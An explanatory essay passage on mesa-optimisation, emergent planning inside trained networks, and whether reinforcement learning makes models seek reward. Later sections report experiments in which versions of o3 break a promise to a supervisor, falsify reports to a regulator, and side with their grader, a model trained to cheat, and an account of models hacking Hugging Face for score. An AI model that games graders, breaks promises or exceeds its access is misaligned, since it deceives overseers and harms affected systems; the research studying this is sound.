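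Hubinger and colleagues use "optimiser" for the whole network that runs a search, and warn against imagining a smaller agent inside it. Their example is TreeQN, whose designers built in a search through a tree of possible futures. They suggest that an ordinary network might learn a similar procedure on its own, but in 2019 they had no example of an agent that had done so.

### Selection and control

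In *Selection vs Control*, Demski objects that this definition covers only one of two things that people call optimisation. *Selection* tries many candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs the best one it found, so a bad candidate wastes only the time spent on it. *Control* can follow only one path, and each action affects which actions are possible afterwards. A heat-seeking missile, for example, gets only one flight. *Control vs Selection*, a later essay building on the distinction, contrasts the missile with a device that could teleport its user anywhere and back, so that the user could find the target by visiting one place after another.

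It is much easier to measure how well selection works than how well control works. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring optimisation by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Three of the heating controller's eight schedules end at 20 degrees, so a random choice would succeed 37.5% of the time. The missile has no such list of options, so its score depends on what we imagine it would have done otherwise, such as flying straight on or steering at random.

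Demski compares several systems that seem increasingly like agents. The last column of the table applies the structural definition to them.

| System | Senses and corrects | Represents its target explicitly | Searches among options | Optimiser under the structural definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Usually | No | No |
| Plant | Yes | Apparently not | No | No |
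| Guided missile | Yes | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The missile is the most awkward case for the definition. It may have a simple world model that tracks the target, and it may calculate how to get there, but it does not meet the definition if it uses a fixed formula.

The two kinds of process are often nested. A chess program is a controller, since it can't take back a move, but it chooses each move by searching through possible continuations. A search can also contain a controller, because deciding which candidate to examine next uses time that the search can't get back. Demski considered several ways to make the boundary precise and found none fully satisfactory. One proposal was that only the final result matters in selection, while every outcome along the way matters in control. Evolution is a counterexample, because it selects among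 organisms but every generation has to survive. Demski also suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system.

### Dangerous behaviour without search

Some critics think the structural definition misses much of the safety problem it was meant to help identify. *Malign generalization without internal search* argues that an agent can skilfully pursue the wrong thing by switching between rules of thumb. For example, a lunar lander trained only on red landing pads might learn rules for firing its thrusters according to the position of the red ground. If the pad were then a different colour, the lander could land perfectly in the wrong place without having compared any plans.

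*Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* adds that humans would probably not meet the definition, since no part of the brain seems to contain an explicit objective function that people maximise. It also mentions a small network, trained in a game with chests and keys, that does no search but always heads for the nearest key. One reply to the essay proposed talking about goals without assuming that an optimiser pursues them, and another proposed using Dennett's predictive test instead.

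Search may also be spread across parts that don't search individually. A comment on the lunar-lander essay gives the example of ants, which collectively search for food by following simple rules. In rare conditions, the same rules make them circle in a "death spiral", which would be hard to predict from the behaviour of one ant.

Search also does not guarantee that a system will achieve anything. As a commenter on *Selection vs Control* pointed out, a search takes place within a world model, and if the model is wrong, the system may not optimise anything in its surroundings. Hubinger and colleagues concede much of this in a footnote. They assume that a system that searches will have coherent objectives and call the assumption reasonable, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

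Search still gives a reason to expect competence in unfamiliar situations, as with the weaker heater. A collection of rules works in such a situation only if it happens to include a suitable rule. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* leaves open whether "heuristic grab-bags" can reliably achieve complicated goals in varied environments. If they can, proving that a system contains no search would do little to show that it is safe.

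Researchers also disagree about how often training will produce search. A common argument for expecting it is that a short search program can replace a long list of actions. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* replies that search uses computation and memory that the network could use to run a better policy, and that the usual training method has little or no preference for short programs. The essay allows that training might still favour control. Experiments on game-playing networks show that training can also produce something close to search.

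### Planning in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019 Guez and colleagues introduced a network that plays the game well without a built-in model of the game or a built-in planning procedure. The network is *recurrent*, meaning that it carries information from one step to the next, and it solves more levels if it gets extra time before its first move.

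Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether this network plans. They counted it as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. To look for plans, they trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a given fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer of the network held for one square to predict either whether a box would ever leave that square again and in which direction, or whether the agent would step onto the square and from where.

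The probes did far better than probes given only the board, so they were not just computing good moves from the board position. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait for five steps.

The researchers then altered the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long route, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the activation pattern that a probe associated with "never" to the squares of the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the start of the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8% of the walking levels and 80.6% of the box-pushing levels. Random patterns of similar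 strength succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1% of these levels, respectively.

This is strong evidence that the plans influence what the agent does. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which a decoded route ran into an obstacle and then changed.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a more direct way to read the plans in a network of the same design. The network's activations are arranged in *channels*, each with one number for every square of the board. In the 59 they call path channels, a high number at a square usually means that a box or the agent will leave that square in a particular direction. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step, the network's success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, and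 erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

The researchers also saw how the network builds a route. Its weights start short segments beside boxes and targets and extend them square by square. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a segment and erase it, so a different route can replace it. If two directions compete at one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers removed the connections that cause this suppression, both routes stayed active. When they strengthened the connections that extend routes by a factor of 1.4, a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

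Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that some trained agents optimise internally. The network they studied does seem to have options and ways to evaluate and choose between them. Its objective is less clearly represented. Training deducted 0.1 points for every step, so the network should prefer short routes, and it generally does, but the path channels contain no record of a route's length.

The agent takes shorter routes because the network finishes building them first. If a route grew by one square at each end per round of computation, a six-square route would be complete after three rounds and a ten-square route after five. The researchers used this to make the agent choose the longer of two paths. The network appears to represent the goal of reaching targets, but not the goal of reaching them quickly. Its preference for speed is a side effect of how the search runs, although an observer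 would naturally say that its goal is to solve levels quickly.

### Look-ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine in which a neural network suggests moves and a separate program searches through their consequences. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) switched off the search program to test whether the network looks ahead by itself. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one did not. Each puzzle had one best line of at least three moves, beginning with the player's first move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

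The researchers made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that greatly lowered the probability the network gave to the original best move. They then ran the network on the original board but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered board, a technique called *activation patching*. Patching the square where the third move would end had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the first move's destination, patching the most sensitive of the other squares would typically have cut it only to about 37%.

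One connection in the network often carried information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Removing it by setting one of about 1.5 million similar numbers to zero was enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also identify the third move with 92% accuracy.

These results show that the network represents a future move and uses it, but a search must also compare alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined 609 puzzles with two lines that the network rated about equally. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as one would expect if it compared the lines. Cruz also found faint traces of the seventh move, but could not say whether the network was planning or using sophisticated pattern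 matching. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found that the network computes its candidate moves along largely separate, parallel pathways. If this is search, it differs from the kind in which a program examines one continuation after another.

The network does not always play the move its look-ahead supports. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would play if it stopped at each successive layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the right answer and the final output was wrong. Look-ahead worked much as it did in solved puzzles, but the last layers replaced the winning move, usually with a quieter one. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles.

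To test whether caution was responsible, Sandmann and colleagues changed the activations near the end of the network so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. The training objective does not seem to be the cause, because the search that supplies the network's training targets would have strongly favoured the right move in these positions.

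Finding a planning procedure inside a network is therefore not enough to predict what the network will do. Someone who had found only the look-ahead would have expected the network to sacrifice the piece. But its choice of move also depends on layers biased towards cautious moves, and these can override a winning plan.

When its search program is switched back on and has enough time, Leela finds most of the moves that the network alone discards. So the full engine's optimiser is partly a trained network and partly ordinary software.

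### Where a language-model agent does its planning

A language-model agent is divided in a similar way, and its goal may be a sentence in the prompt. The model produces text one *token*, or word fragment, at a time. It often writes out its reasoning before acting, and a surrounding program selects the model's input and carries out its actions. Planning could take place in any of these parts.

A language model can do some planning before it writes anything down. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning in this way only if it has an internal representation that causes it to produce a particular word later and also shapes the words leading up to it. For example, a model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to choose "an" before it can write "accountant". In the Qwen-3 models they tested, switching off the features that represented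 "accountant" made "an" less likely. Strengthening those features often corrected models that had wrongly chosen "a".

Predicting a model's later words from its activations is much weaker evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen point out that a probe could predict the output of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, although counting requires no plan. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes activations that only contain information about a plan from those the model uses.

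The Qwen-3 models seldom planned far ahead. When completing a rhyming couplet, they often identified a rhyme in advance but did not build the line towards it. An earlier study found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did build towards its rhyme, using a representation of "rabbit" to write a line about hunger that ended with that word. Hanna and Ameisen examined the internal features of Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Planning improved with size, so these limits may not apply to the strongest current models.

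*How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) also found a short internal planning horizon in models that were writing out their reasoning. If the activations cover only the next few steps, the written reasoning probably holds much of the longer plan. The written reasoning would then be part of the optimiser, and editing it should change what the agent does.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal state before and after it reasoned. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a grid in text form and told it to reach the goal square. Probes recovered a rough map of the grid with about 75% accuracy before reasoning and about 60% afterwards, but their accuracy at predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5% (guessing would give 25%). Reasoning seems to have turned information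 about the grid into a decision about the next step.

The map also helps explain some of the agent's mistakes. On average, 57.9% of its bad moves would have been good if the decoded map had been correct. However, Arghal and colleagues could not show that the map or the plan drove the agent's choices. Patching activations changed the agent's actions only when they patched every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or just before the action. So their probes may have found information that the model contained but did not use, at least not in that form.

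Something besides the sentence in the prompt influenced where this agent went. In one version of the task, Arghal and colleagues added a key but no door for it to open. The agent picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs, and three-quarters of its bad moves took it towards the key. They suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction did not fully suppress this association.

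Some agents leave the search to software. In *Schema* (2026), a language model explores an unknown environment and writes a program that predicts its behaviour. The model then writes a test that recognises the target situation, chooses a search method and sets a limit on computation. The surrounding software searches using the program's predictions and returns a sequence of actions. If the model chooses to use the sequence, the software carries out the actions one at a time and stops when a prediction is wrong.

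The table compares where four systems keep the parts involved in planning.

| System | What specifies the goal | What predicts results | What compares options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban network | Activations that mark targets | Learned weights that extend routes | Competing path channels |
| Leela with its search program | The network's estimate of who will win | The rules of chess and the network | The search program, guided by the network |
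| Grid agent of Arghal and colleagues | Mainly a sentence in the prompt | Probably the model's rough map | Probably the activations and the written reasoning |
| Schema | A test written by the model | A program written by the model | A search run by the software |

In Schema, the software's search fits the structural definition almost perfectly, since it looks through sequences of actions for one that passes an explicit test. But the test may describe only a waypoint, or a situation in which the model can learn something. Whatever makes the model choose that target lies outside the search, so someone who inspected only the search could mistake the subgoal for the agent's final goal.

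Other agents divide the work among several calls to the same model. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes arrangements in which one prompt splits a task into parts, separate prompts handle the parts, and a final prompt combines the results. The prompt for one part may not mention the overall goal. The agent may still pursue that goal competently, even though the calls are connected only by the program that passes text between them.

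That program also determines how long a goal stated in words stays in force. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) models an agent whose instructions are active only while they are available to the language model, for instance in its prompt or in a document the program has retrieved. Unlike a thermostat's dial, which stays connected to the switch, an instruction can drop out of the prompt when the program shortens a long conversation. The model could then keep planning just as well towards whatever goal the remaining text suggests.

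## The process that gives a system its goal

An instruction in a prompt comes from whoever typed it. It is harder to say where the grid agent's attraction to useless keys came from. Nobody asked for it, and Arghal and colleagues could only suggest that the model had picked it up from games. Trained systems get many of their goals indirectly like this. Developers choose a score and an algorithm that adjusts the system until it scores well, and whatever goal the system ends up with is a by-product of those adjustments.

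### Purpose and goal

Hubinger and colleagues use *purpose* for what a process has optimised a system to do, and *goal* for what the system itself optimises for. Every AI system has a purpose in this sense, but only those that search for options that score well on an objective of their own have goals. A bottle cap, for example, has a purpose but no goal. The older literature uses *purpose* differently. Rosenblueth and colleagues called a torpedo purposeful because of how it moves, but said a clock is not, whatever its maker intended.

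The *base optimiser* is the algorithm that trains the system. It is usually a form of *gradient descent*, which calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, then shifts all the parameters slightly in the directions that improve it. The base optimiser's criterion is called the base objective, and in reinforcement learning it is generally the expected sum of rewards. Sometimes the trained system is also an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a *mesa-optimiser* and its criterion the mesa-objective. "Mesa" is a Greek word that others had proposed as the opposite of "meta".

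Suppose a company trains a heating controller in simulated houses, with a reward equal to the occupants' comfort minus the cost of fuel. All the simulated families like 20 degrees. If the controller learns to plan, it might search for the cheapest schedule that keeps the room at 20. The base objective is comfort minus fuel cost, while the mesa-objective would be 20 degrees at low cost. The programmers wrote only the base objective. The mesa-objective survived training because pursuing it earned high rewards in those houses, but it would leave a family that likes 23 degrees too cold. If the controller had instead learned a table of temperatures and actions, it would have no mesa-objective, although the base objective would be the same.

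Mesa-optimisation differs from *meta-learning*, in which designers deliberately build a system whose task is optimisation, such as tuning another system's training. A mesa-optimiser can appear on any task where searching helps earn a good score, whether or not anyone intended it.

### The analogy with evolution

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the two levels with biological evolution. To a first approximation, natural selection favours organisms with high *inclusive genetic fitness*, roughly their success in getting copies of their genes into later generations, including through relatives. Plants achieve this through fixed responses that selection has already filtered. Humans also plan, so they can do things that are new in their evolutionary history, such as building computers. But people tend not to care how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. In the analogy,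 evolution is the base optimiser and fitness is the base objective, while a human brain is a mesa-optimiser with its own objectives.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues say that the real situation is more complicated and that they do not expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny. They offer it to explain the concepts and, to some extent, as an existence proof. It shows that a process selecting for one thing can produce a planner that pursues another, but not how often this happens or whether gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters directly, produces such planners as readily as natural selection does.

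The analogy between training and evolution also leaves out what people learn during their lives. Babies are born with few goals beyond suckling, and people acquire nearly all their other goals by learning from pleasant and painful experiences. Natural selection shaped what people find pleasant or painful, and those feelings led one person to like ice cream and another to like chess. Anyone comparing a trained network with a person has to decide whether training corresponds to evolution, to childhood, or partly to each.

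### Red doors and a coin

In Hubinger and colleagues' red-door mazes, an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things both earn a reward of 1 in every maze. The reward therefore can't determine which agent training produces, even if the designers add more mazes of the same kind. The outcome depends on something else, such as whether colours or shapes are easier for the network to detect.

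The designers could deliberately include mazes that distinguish the two goals. If one maze in a hundred had a blue door and a red vase, the agent that seeks red things would go to the vase in that maze and average 0.99 overall. Training would then slightly favour the agent that seeks doors. But the designers would have to anticipate the vase and everything else that might be confused with a door.

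Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimiser *robustly aligned* if its objective agrees with the base objective in new conditions as well as old ones, and *pseudo-aligned* if they agree only on past training data. An agent that searches for routes to red things is pseudo-aligned. When the doors turn blue, it navigates the maze as skilfully as before but goes to the red vase.

In an early and much-cited experiment from 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game, rewarding it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent could still get past the obstacles, but it tended to ignore the coin and continue to the end of the level.

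Experiments in CoinRun confirmed that an agent can keep its skill in new conditions while heading for the wrong thing. They did not show that the agent had a mesa-objective, because a habit of running right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour without any search. A system can make this kind of mistake without pursuing anything. In 2018 Zech and colleagues described a network for diagnosing pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray instead of relying on signs of the disease.

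### Reward as a cause and reward as a target

In the essay *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), Vladimir Mikulik, one of Hubinger's co-authors, distinguished reward, which is what training optimises a system for, from utility, which is what the system itself optimises for. Even if training selects for reward, it does not follow that a well-trained agent wants reward.

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reward explains how an agent came to have its dispositions, but that this does not mean the agent wants reward. One of Turner's examples, which Betley's *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (2026) also discusses, is an AI system that has learned to collect trash. When a classifier detects trash near the centre of the system's view, a motor routine grabs it. Neither the classifier nor the routine refers to reward.

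A simplified training rule makes it easier to see where the reward enters. Suppose the system grabs a piece of trash with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is its only adjustable parameter. Each time it does so, the training program applies the rule

θ ← θ + *R*(1 − *p*)

where *R* is the reward. If θ starts at 0, the system grabs trash half the time. One grab with a reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to about 62%, and another raises the probability to about 71%. A grab with a reward of 0 changes nothing. The reward appears in the training program's formula, but the finished system contains only θ and a rule for using it. It has no representation of reward, so it cannot be seeking any.

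A more capable system could have such a representation. A language model trained on text about machine learning will have learned what reward is and may be able to predict what its developers are likely to score. If it sometimes chooses actions by predicting what would score well, and those actions do score well, training will strengthen that way of choosing. Turner's argument shows that we cannot infer that a system desires reward just because reward shaped it, so experiments are needed to find out whether a particular system does.

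### What "loss" and "reward" refer to

Researchers can't run those experiments until they know what wanting reward would consist of, and common ways of talking about training make this unclear. "Loss" can refer to a calculation that a computer performs during training, or to the mathematical function behind it. Both uses are harmless, but confusion starts when people say that a loss function is "aligned with" a goal, or that an agent "wants to minimise its loss".

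Suppose a developer says that a loss function is aligned with the goal of writing good novels. This might mean that a system can get a low loss only by writing a good novel. It might mean that, in an idealised version of the learning problem, only the sort of text found in good novels minimises the loss. Or it might mean that training with this loss produces a model that people can easily prompt to write good novels. The third claim could be true even if the loss never assesses a novel and only measures, for example, how well a model predicts the next word.

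Hubinger and colleagues define inner alignment as agreement between the mesa-objective and the loss function, but this definition leaves the same room for interpretation. It would be clearer to describe how the trained system should make decisions, and then explain why training with a particular loss would produce a system that decides that way.

An agent that "wants low loss" might want a low number in the memory that stores the loss, or it might want its predictions to match the real answers. Overwriting the number would satisfy only the first desire. Similarly, an agent that "wants reward" might want to do whatever the reward formula scores highly, to replace the formula with one that gives higher scores, or to be the version of the system that training keeps. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some of these neighbouring motivations are at least as plausible as a desire for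 reward, and that they carry different risks.

### Reward as a measure of success

Another response to Turner separates two senses of "goal". A *target state* is a state of the world an agent acts to reach, such as eating an ice cream. A *success metric* is a quantity the agent uses to represent a state's value, such as the value that a pleasant taste conveys. On this view, Turner is right that agents don't typically learn to pursue reward as a target state, but reward is still a success metric, and agents acquire their target states by optimising for it.

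The argument is strongest for agents that keep learning while they act. Suppose someone rates vanilla ice cream at 7 and has never tried pistachio, which is equally likely to be a 9 or a 3. On a single visit, vanilla is the better choice, because pistachio averages 6. Over ten visits, always choosing vanilla gives a total of 70. Trying pistachio once and then choosing the better flavour gives an average total of 6 + 9 × 8 = 78, because the better flavour is equally likely to be a 9 or a 7. To see that trying pistachio is worthwhile, the person needs a scale on which to compare the flavours and the value of finding out. A model whose parameters no longer change does not face this trade-off between acting on its goals and revising them.

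Neuroscience provides a second argument. The dominant view in motivation research is that animals compare very different goods, such as food and rest, using a common currency of value in the brain.

These arguments give good grounds for thinking that some learners represent value on a single scale, but not that such learners aim at the reward signal. People use signals from their eyes to judge how far away a tree is, but they are judging the distance, not the signals. Some learners also explore without estimating what the information is worth. For example, a common method in reinforcement learning is to make the agent act at random in a fixed share of cases, say 5%. Human brains also contain much besides a system for learning from reward, so human motivation is weak evidence about trained networks in either direction.

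### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent that wants reward and knows that doors earn it will go to the blue door in a maze, and so will an agent that wants doors. An experimenter could tell the two apart by convincing the agent that the reward had changed.

| What the agent seeks | Red door | Blue door and red vase | Blue door and red vase, when the agent believes that only vases earn reward |
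|---|---|---|---|
| Doors | Door | Door | Door |
| Red things | Door | Vase | Vase |
| Reward | Door | Door | Vase |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) applies this idea to language models. It defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its *grader*, the automated process that scores its outputs, and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The trash collector would not count as reward-seeking, however much reward it earned, because it has no beliefs about a grader.

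The researchers changed a model's beliefs by training it further on invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy of the model trained on documents describing a grader that rewards list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python) and OpenAI leaders who prefer the longer for-loop. For a second copy, the documents reversed these preferences. Each copy trained on roughly 4,600 documents about the grader and a similar number about the leaders. The documents covered only these preferences and never how AI models behaved, so that a model couldn't just imitate what it had read. The researchers avoided stating the preferences in a prompt because a model might not believe the prompt or might recognise that it was being tested.

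The experiment needed two opposed parties because an earlier version with only one had failed. One test model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required comprehensions, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose only goal was to help users might infer that users like whatever the grader rewards. If the documents describe users as wanting the opposite, the goal of helping users no longer explains why a model does what the grader rewards.

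The measure compares how often each copy produces a given feature, such as comprehensions:

gap = rate when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't − rate when the other party wants it and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please one party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gap was always in favour of the party that the model had been trained to please. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its tasks for reward. Its average gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

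Højmark and colleagues then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, although the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set users, leaders and EU law against one another, without the grader. Training had apparently made the model more responsive to graders specifically, not to authorities in general.

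Coding style has no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but its task then turned out to be impossible without that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who value honesty, and the other set swapped what the grader rewards with what the leaders value. The last column of the table gives the odds of breaking the promise under the first set divided by the odds under the second.

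| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it saw any of the documents, so the 87% does not mean that they made it dishonest. The large change came when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In the early version, both sets of documents lowered the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty and promises. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, reports a similar pattern in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified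 reports to a regulator.

A fixed habit of finishing tasks would not explain these results, because it should have persisted whatever the model believed about the grader. The late version behaved more as though it had a pointer to whatever graders reward. So reward, or something close to it, can become part of what a trained model aims for, at least on some tasks. Describing the finding still requires Turner's distinction, because the early version had also learned from reward but was much less sensitive to what the grader wanted.

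The late version seems to seek the approval of a grader as it imagines one, which is different from the number in a training formula. Højmark and colleagues also count a monitor that watches a model after training as a grader. Their measure doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification. They limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested.

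The trend may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, and did not find the effect. This is a reason not to assume that this kind of training automatically produces reward-seeking, although one failed replication on a different model does not refute the o3 result.

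Evidence from inside a model would complement these behavioural tests. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found that its model Claude Fable 5 represents easily exploited environments differently from ones that are hard to exploit, and that this difference grew over training. When the researchers altered the model's activations to weaken its representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward, so the representation was helping to produce the behaviour.

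### Seeking reward and exploiting it

A model that finds an unintended way to score well is *reward-hacking*, which it can do without seeking reward, though people often assume otherwise. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026), Meinke, who worked on the o3 experiments, gives examples of both. An agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles to collect points instead of finishing the race. It exploited the reward but had no concept of reward to seek. A model that seeks reward without hacking it might notice that it could cheat on a programming test, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and solve the problem honestly.

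The honest programmer is the more worrying of the two, because it behaves well only as long as it expects a competent grader. Meinke explains the hacking of Hugging Face this way. Training presumably never rewarded a model for breaking into that company's systems, so Meinke thinks the models worked out that it would help them get a high score. This explanation goes further than the o3 experiments, which changed the models' beliefs under controlled conditions, because the incident offers no second copy of the model with opposite beliefs for comparison.

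### Why training might favour reward-seeking

When training reinforces a behaviour, it also strengthens whatever produced it. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, describes this as a competition between motivations. When an action earns a high reward, the motivation behind it becomes more likely to guide the model in similar situations, and other motivations become less likely to. A motivation that leads to high reward in many situations can therefore be strengthened in all of them.

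*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a mathematical toy model, with the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. In the model, enough diversity lets reasoning about reward dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start. The threshold is roughly a straight line when diversity and the initial probability of reward-seeking are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold reduction in that probability requires multiplying diversity by about the same factor.

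A simpler example has 1,000 training episodes divided equally among some number of environments. Each environment has a local habit that succeeds only there, while reward-seeking succeeds everywhere. Each local habit starts with 100 times the weight of reward-seeking, and every episode multiplies by 1.01 the weight of each strategy that would succeed in it.

| Number of environments | Growth of each local habit | Growth of reward-seeking | Final weights |
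|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000 | 21,000 | Local habit ahead, 100 to 1 |
| 2 | 1.01⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 145 | 21,000 | Reward-seeking ahead, about 1.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7 | 21,000 | Reward-seeking ahead, about 77 to 1 |

The amount of training is the same in every row. Spreading that training over more environments gives each local habit less practice but doesn't reduce practice at reward-seeking.

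Researchers have begun to develop ways to test such arguments. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and co-authors, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduce *Trait Selection Decomposition*. This formal framework measures which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on real models. They argue that such measurements give researchers a common basis for comparing explanations of why traits spread, most of which have so far been qualitative. The framework covers how common a trait becomes and why, so finding out whether a particular model has reward as a target still requires an experiment like the one on o3.

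Diversity explains why training might produce a general motivation rather than a collection of local habits, but not which general motivation it produces. A sincere wish to do what the user asks would also work in nearly every environment, so it would benefit from variety in the same way as reward-seeking. Which one prevails depends on how common each is at the start, and on how often the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. Every flawed test that a model can pass by cheating gives reward-seeking an advantage over sincerity.

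Better graders would remove that advantage without reversing it. With a perfect grader, a model that seeks reward and one that wants to help earn the same score, so training doesn't favour either, just as with the red doors. Adding mazes with blue doors solves the problem for an agent that seeks red things, but not for one that seeks reward, because that agent goes wherever the new mazes reward it.

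Some developers therefore try to change which motivation training strengthens when it rewards an action. In *inoculation prompting*, they tell the model during training that exploiting a flawed test is acceptable. If the model then exploits it, the reward should strengthen obedience to instructions rather than a desire for reward. Puria warns that nobody can yet predict whether this will work. The training might still strengthen reward-seeking and only teach the model to confine it to environments with certain features.

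Removing a model's general knowledge about graders could also go wrong. Puria sketches a case in which a model complies literally with automated graders but pays more attention to what people mean. If it knew less about automated graders, it might no longer associate literal compliance specifically with them. Literal compliance would still earn high rewards, so the model might start complying literally with people too.

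## Testing whether a goal can be changed while the optimiser stays

Developers who use inoculation prompting hope to change a model's goal without making the model less skilled. This is possible only if the goal and the optimiser are separate enough for one to change while the other stays the same. One way to test this is to alter the goal representation and leave the rest of the system unchanged. If the goal and the optimiser are separate, the system should pursue a different target about as skilfully as it pursued the old one.

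A thermostat passes this test because turning the dial changes its target without making it less reliable. A controller that looks up its heating schedule in a table fails because no single entry represents the target temperature of 20 degrees.

An edit that only damages a system will stop it reaching its old target, so the experimenter has to check that it can reach the new one. An edit to the world model can also be mistaken for a change of goal, because it can redirect a system whose goal is the same. For example, a driver who hears that the bakery has moved will go to a different street, but still wants bread.

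### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists ran a test of this kind on rats long before anyone could edit a neural network. A hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food and expects pressing to produce it, or the lever and the box may trigger pressing as a habit, without any representation of the food. Both kinds of rat behave alike while the food remains appealing. *Outcome devaluation* distinguishes them by making the food unappealing to the rat away from the lever, then testing whether the rat still presses.

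Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two foods, one earned by pressing a lever and the other delivered whatever the rats did. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to follow the food with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats sick. In a later test, when pressing the lever produced nothing, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed the lever less than the controls did.

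Both groups had learned to dislike a food, so illness alone can't explain the difference. Because no food arrived during the test, the rats couldn't have learned then that pressing led to a food they disliked. They had to combine two facts they had learned separately, that pressing produces this food and that this food is disgusting.

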